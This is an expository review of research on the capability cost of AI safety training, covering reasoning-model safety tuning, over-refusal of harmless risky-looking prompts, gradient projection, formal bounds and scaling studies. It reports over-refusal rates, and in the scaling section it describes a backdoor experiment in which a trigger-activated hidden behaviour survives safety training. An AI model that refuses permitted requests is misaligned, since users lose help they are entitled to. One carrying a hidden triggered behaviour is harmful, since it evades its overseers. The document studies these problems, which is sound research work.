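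The capability loss measured after safety training can depend on how many steps the test problems require. Suppose training lowers the reliability of each reasoning step from 99 to 97 percent. The model's score falls by 2 points on one-step questions, and from 60.5 to 21.8 percent on problems that need 50 correct steps. The change per step is the same, but the larger loss is real for anyone who needs to solve 50-step problems.

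### The cost on harmless prompts that look risky

Researchers usually test safety on dangerous requests and capability on ordinary tasks. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue that these tests miss part of the trade-off. Ordinary tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so worse performance on them mostly reflects side effects such as forgetting. A question about how to kill a computer process can trigger safety behaviour, even though the best response is to help.

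They therefore used three sets of harmless prompts that look risky. They compared four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions altered so that their weights no longer produced the activation direction associated with refusal. Another model judged which response was more helpful, in English and five other languages. They defined "safety cost" as the share of comparisons that the altered version won.

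The loss was generally larger in the other languages than in English. On the hardest prompt set, differences in refusal rates largely explained the pattern. On the other two, the original and altered models often refused at nearly the same rate, but there was still a loss, which counting refusals would have missed. When both models complied, the judge most often preferred one response because it was more practical or covered more.

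Removing the refusal direction leaves the other effects of safety training in place, so the comparison doesn't count any knowledge that both versions have lost. The measured safety cost can also be above zero when the two versions are equally good. If the judge never declares a tie, the altered version wins half the time and the safety cost is 50 percent. Subtracting the English value removes this baseline only if ties are about equally common in every language.

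A small loss of capability can also mean that safety training had little effect, as happened with Qwen3-32B in several languages. Yoon and colleagues also found many cases where a language had both weaker protection and a larger loss of capability than English, so its users weren't trading one for the other.

### How large have the reported taxes been?

Early evidence suggested that the alignment tax shrinks as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises a 2022 experiment in which models below about 10 billion parameters lost some capability after RLHF, but models with 13 and 52 billion scored higher on tests without worked examples. Askell and colleagues had earlier found that large models lost little capability when aligned with a prompt instead of training, although on one language test the loss didn't depend on model size. These results are now mainly of historical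 interest, because they predate models trained to reason at length before answering.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found much larger losses in such reasoning models. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. The DirectRefusal dataset pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while the SafeChain dataset contains long reasoning written by another model.

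| | AIME24 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The capability loss after DirectRefusal is too large and consistent to be noise. The evidence for SafeChain is weaker, because its 10-point drop on AIME24 is a difference of only three problems out of 30.

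Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for two other models show how much the trade-off depends on the safety data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal but only 1.0 after SafeChain, whose reasoning came from a related model. However, SafeChain reduced its harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points after SafeChain without becoming safer (its harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent), so that result isn't a trade-off. All the runs used one learning rate and a fixed number of passes, so they can't show how much capability a model would lose under gentler training.

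The short, fixed thoughts in the DirectRefusal data may also have taught the model to stop thinking early, which would hurt its performance on competition mathematics. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter reasoning traces improved the trade-off.

### Methods that make the tax smaller

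If a better method reduces the loss on the same tests, the larger loss wasn't inevitable. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* provides a fairly direct comparison. All three of its methods train on prompts from SafeChain. In the paper's SafeChain baseline, the model imitates a larger model's responses. ThinkSafe filters the model's own responses for safety and then imitates them. OPSA trains on responses that the model writes during training. A frozen copy of the same model, given a hidden instruction to be safe or helpful, supplies target probabilities for every token. These are averages over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters:

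| | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning and coding score | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 | |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 | 4.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 | 3.5 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 | 0.4 |

On average, OPSA made the models safer than the other methods did, with about a tenth of the loss in capability. The tests stayed the same, so most of the original loss came from the training method. The models trained with SafeChain and ThinkSafe did solve fewer problems, so the loss wasn't an artifact of the tests.

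The tax averaged 0.4 points, with results ranging from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 2.5. The gain, in Qwen3-8B, came entirely from coding. Its two coding scores rose by 5.6 and 10.4 points, while its scores on the three mathematics and science tests fell by 0.4 to 2.2.

OPSA also made all five models refuse more harmless prompts. In one set of harmless prompts, Qwen3-1.7B refused none before training and 21 percent afterward. The paper counts these refusals in its safety score and not in its reasoning score. A developer who counted them as lost capability would report a larger loss from the same results.

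Gradient projection tries to remove the conflict from each training step. In *SAVeR²*, Sun and colleagues compare the gradient of the safety loss, g_s, with the gradient of the reasoning loss, g_r. For a small step of size η, adding the safety update costs reasoning about −η g_s·g_r. If the product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

new g_s = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, if g_s = (1, −0.5) and g_r = (0, 1), the original safety step raises the reasoning loss by 0.5η to first order, while a step using the corrected gradient, (1, 0), leaves it unchanged. Sun and colleagues report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. They describe the correction as eliminating the tax, but the derivation covers only the sampled reasoning data and ignores terms of order η².

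This definition sets the tax to zero whenever the reasoning score rises, so noise raises the average tax. If safety training has no effect and the measured change varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average tax is 0.4 points, whereas a signed difference would average zero.

The overall tax compares the final model with the starting one, but the formula for a single step compares it with a model trained only on reasoning data. Suppose a model scores 60 at the start, would score 66 after training on the reasoning data alone, and scores 61 with safety data mixed in. It has no tax relative to the starting model, but a tax of 5 points relative to the model trained only on reasoning data. Comparing with the starting model can therefore miss a loss of capability whenever a method mixes general training data into safety training.

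Sun and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, collect gradients from a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers and remove every component of the safety gradient that lies in the space they span. They trained two models with SFT followed by DPO, with and without this step:

| | Qwen2.5-7B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, general | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Llama-3.1-8B, general |
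|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| SFT and DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| SFT and DPO with projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Projection reduced the alignment tax, the loss in average score on six general tests, from 5.1 to 1.9 points for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama. Average safety across four tests stayed nearly the same. Both averages are unweighted. But Llama did worse on one safety test, WildChat, scoring 45.8 with projection and 59.4 without it. In an SFT experiment, projection also made training take about 60 percent longer, so some of the trade-off shifted from capability to computing time.

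The paper's headline figure is the average percentage change in score from the starting model over all ten tests. On this scale, projection raised Qwen's gain from 33.98 to 42.74. About 7.5 of these 8.8 points came from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the model scored 0.53 percent without projection and 3.03 percent with it. The starting score was 3.33 percent, so this difference of 2.5 percentage points counted as 75 percent. The plain average of the ten scores was just 1.7 points higher with projection.

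This choice of scale can reverse a ranking. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with SFT alone, projection beat low-rank adapters 39.06 to 36.42 on the relative scale, but the adapters narrowly led on a plain average of the same scores, 66.73 to 66.67. They sensibly advise readers to look at the individual tests as well as the aggregate.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, restrict the training signal to a few tokens. They push a copy of the model towards refusal by adding a vector to its activations, and find the 50 tokens whose probabilities this raises most consistently. The original model then learns from the copy on 100 harmful prompts, with a loss that covers only those tokens:

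Σ p(v) log[ p(v) / q(v) ], summed over the 50 tokens v

where p is the student's probability and q is the copy's. The change in average capability ranged from a loss of 0.75 points to a gain of 0.27 across four models. On the same tests, one competing method cost Qwen3-4B 23.7 points.

However, the four models were already fairly safe before training. Attacks succeeded between 2.9 and 5.3 percent of the time before training and between 0.9 and 4.1 percent after it. The small loss in capability is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would lose if its attack success rate had to come down from 60 percent. Two of the older methods also lowered Qwen3-4B's capability by less than 0.3 points.

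The restricted loss also isn't a KL divergence, although the paper treats it as one. It sums over only part of the vocabulary, so it can be negative. It is lowest when the student gives each of the 50 tokens 1/e (about 37 percent) of the probability the copy gives it, rather than when the two match. This may make training gentler, but the loss can't be used to measure distance from the copy.

### What a formal trade-off result proves

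To show that no method can avoid the alignment tax, one would have to prove that every method reduces capability by at least some minimum amount. The title of Chen, Shen and colleagues' (2025) *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* suggests such a proof. Their theory considers a developer who fine-tunes an aligned model for a new task and wants to keep it safe.

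In their first setting, the developer minimises the loss on task data plus λ times the loss on safety data. They prove that

capability gap ≤ λ Σ s(x) KL( safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x )

The capability gap is how far the model's task loss exceeds the best possible value, and s(x) is the share of the safety data that consists of prompt x. The sum includes only prompts that also occur in the task data. For example, the gap is at most 0.1 nats if λ is 0.5, these prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, and the two sets of answers differ by 2 nats on them.

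This is an upper limit on the capability loss, so it can't prove that any loss occurs. If the two datasets share no prompts, the limit is zero, and the theorem guarantees that safety training causes no capability loss. A second theorem sets an upper limit on the loss of safety, and that limit shrinks as λ grows. The two limits move in opposite directions, but this doesn't establish that the actual losses do.

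The proof that safety training need not reduce capability assumes that a model can give the ideal task answers on task prompts and the ideal safe answers everywhere else. This is a strong assumption because both kinds of answer depend on the same weights in a real network, so learning one can disturb the other. The assumption rules out the interference that gradient projection tries to reduce.

Safety and capability unavoidably conflict when they require different answers to the same prompt. If a safety test rewards refusing a question about nerve agents and a chemistry test rewards answering it, no training method can get full marks on both. This conflict comes from how people define safety and capability, so it would exist under any distance metric.

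In the second setting, the developer has no safety data and instead keeps the weights within a Euclidean distance ε of the aligned model. The safety loss can then rise by at most L × ε, where L is the most it can change per unit of distance near that model. With ε = 1, the limit is 0.1 nats if L is 0.1 and 10 nats if L is 10, so the weight distance alone guarantees little about safety.

Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and treated this as the alignment data. Their experiments therefore measure interference between two datasets rather than safety in the usual sense. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with Orca, left a smaller capability gap than fine-tuning on general instructions similar to Orca's. Limiting weight distance held back learning more than mixing in alignment data did. These results fit the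 theory but would need repeating with real safety data.

### Does safety become more expensive as models grow?

Canale asks how the effort needed to make a model safe changes with its size N, and models it as a power law:

burden = a × N^α

An exponent α of 1 means that the burden grows in proportion to size, and a smaller one means that it grows more slowly. Canale proposes three measures of burden:

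- the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds
- the training data or computing power needed to reach a fixed safety target
- the capability lost in reaching that target

The last is the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety. If the level isn't fixed, a method can appear to have a low tax only because it achieved less safety. Both of Canale's preregistered studies measured only the effort needed to reach a target, so they don't show how the tax changes with size.

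The first study reanalysed public data on Pythia text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had trained them to resist inputs altered to cause mistakes. The second fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to give fewer false answers and fewer risky answers to questions about matters such as seeking power. The exponents depend on what counts as success, effort and size:

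| Behaviour | Target | Effort and size | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting altered inputs | At most 10% of attacks succeed | Compute, all parameters | 0.60 |
| Resisting altered inputs | At most 5% | Compute, all parameters | 0.58 |
| Resisting altered inputs | At most 20% | Compute, all parameters | 0.47 |
| Resisting altered inputs | At most 10% | Compute, without embedding parameters | 0.45 |
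| Resisting altered inputs | At most 10% | Training examples, all parameters | −0.42 |
| False answers | At most 10% | Compute, all parameters | 0.09 |
| False answers | Half the model's own starting rate | Compute, all parameters | 0.57 |
| Risky answers | At most 5% | Compute, all parameters | 0.48 |
| Risky answers | Half the model's own starting rate | Compute, all parameters | 0.44 |

Larger models need fewer examples to become robust, but they need more computing power because each example takes more computation to process. The scaling exponent also changes if model size is measured without the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token, because these make up a larger share of small models than of large ones.

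How size is measured affects the exponent more than it affects the comparison between burden and budget. If the burden grows as N^0.6 and the budget as N, measuring size as N² changes the exponents to 0.3 and 0.5, but the burden still grows more slowly than the budget.

The results for false answers show how an absolute target can favour large models. Before any correction, the rate of false answers fell from 53 percent in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 12 percent in the largest, which was only 2 points above the target. When each model instead had to halve its own starting rate, most of the apparent advantage of size disappeared. Risky answers started at similar rates in models of all sizes, so changing the target hardly affected their exponent.

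The exponent also depends on the range of model sizes. For risky answers, it was 0.48 across all the models and 0.71 when Canale left out those below 3 billion parameters. Canale proves that if total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates, so a fit to small models underestimates the burden on larger ones. Whether real safety problems add up this way is unknown. In the Qwen experiments, correcting false answers also reduced risky ones, so the work needed for the two partly overlapped.

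Some problems had no measurable exponent. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five models that appeared only after a trigger phrase. When the safety training included the trigger, 256 or fewer examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger in training, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

The limit on lost capability also affected the measured effort. A Qwen model counted as corrected only if its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within 2 points of its starting value. In a repeat with Qwen3 models, the exponent for risky answers was 0.30 with this rule and 0.59 without it, because the smallest model could reach the safety target only by losing more capability than the rule allowed.
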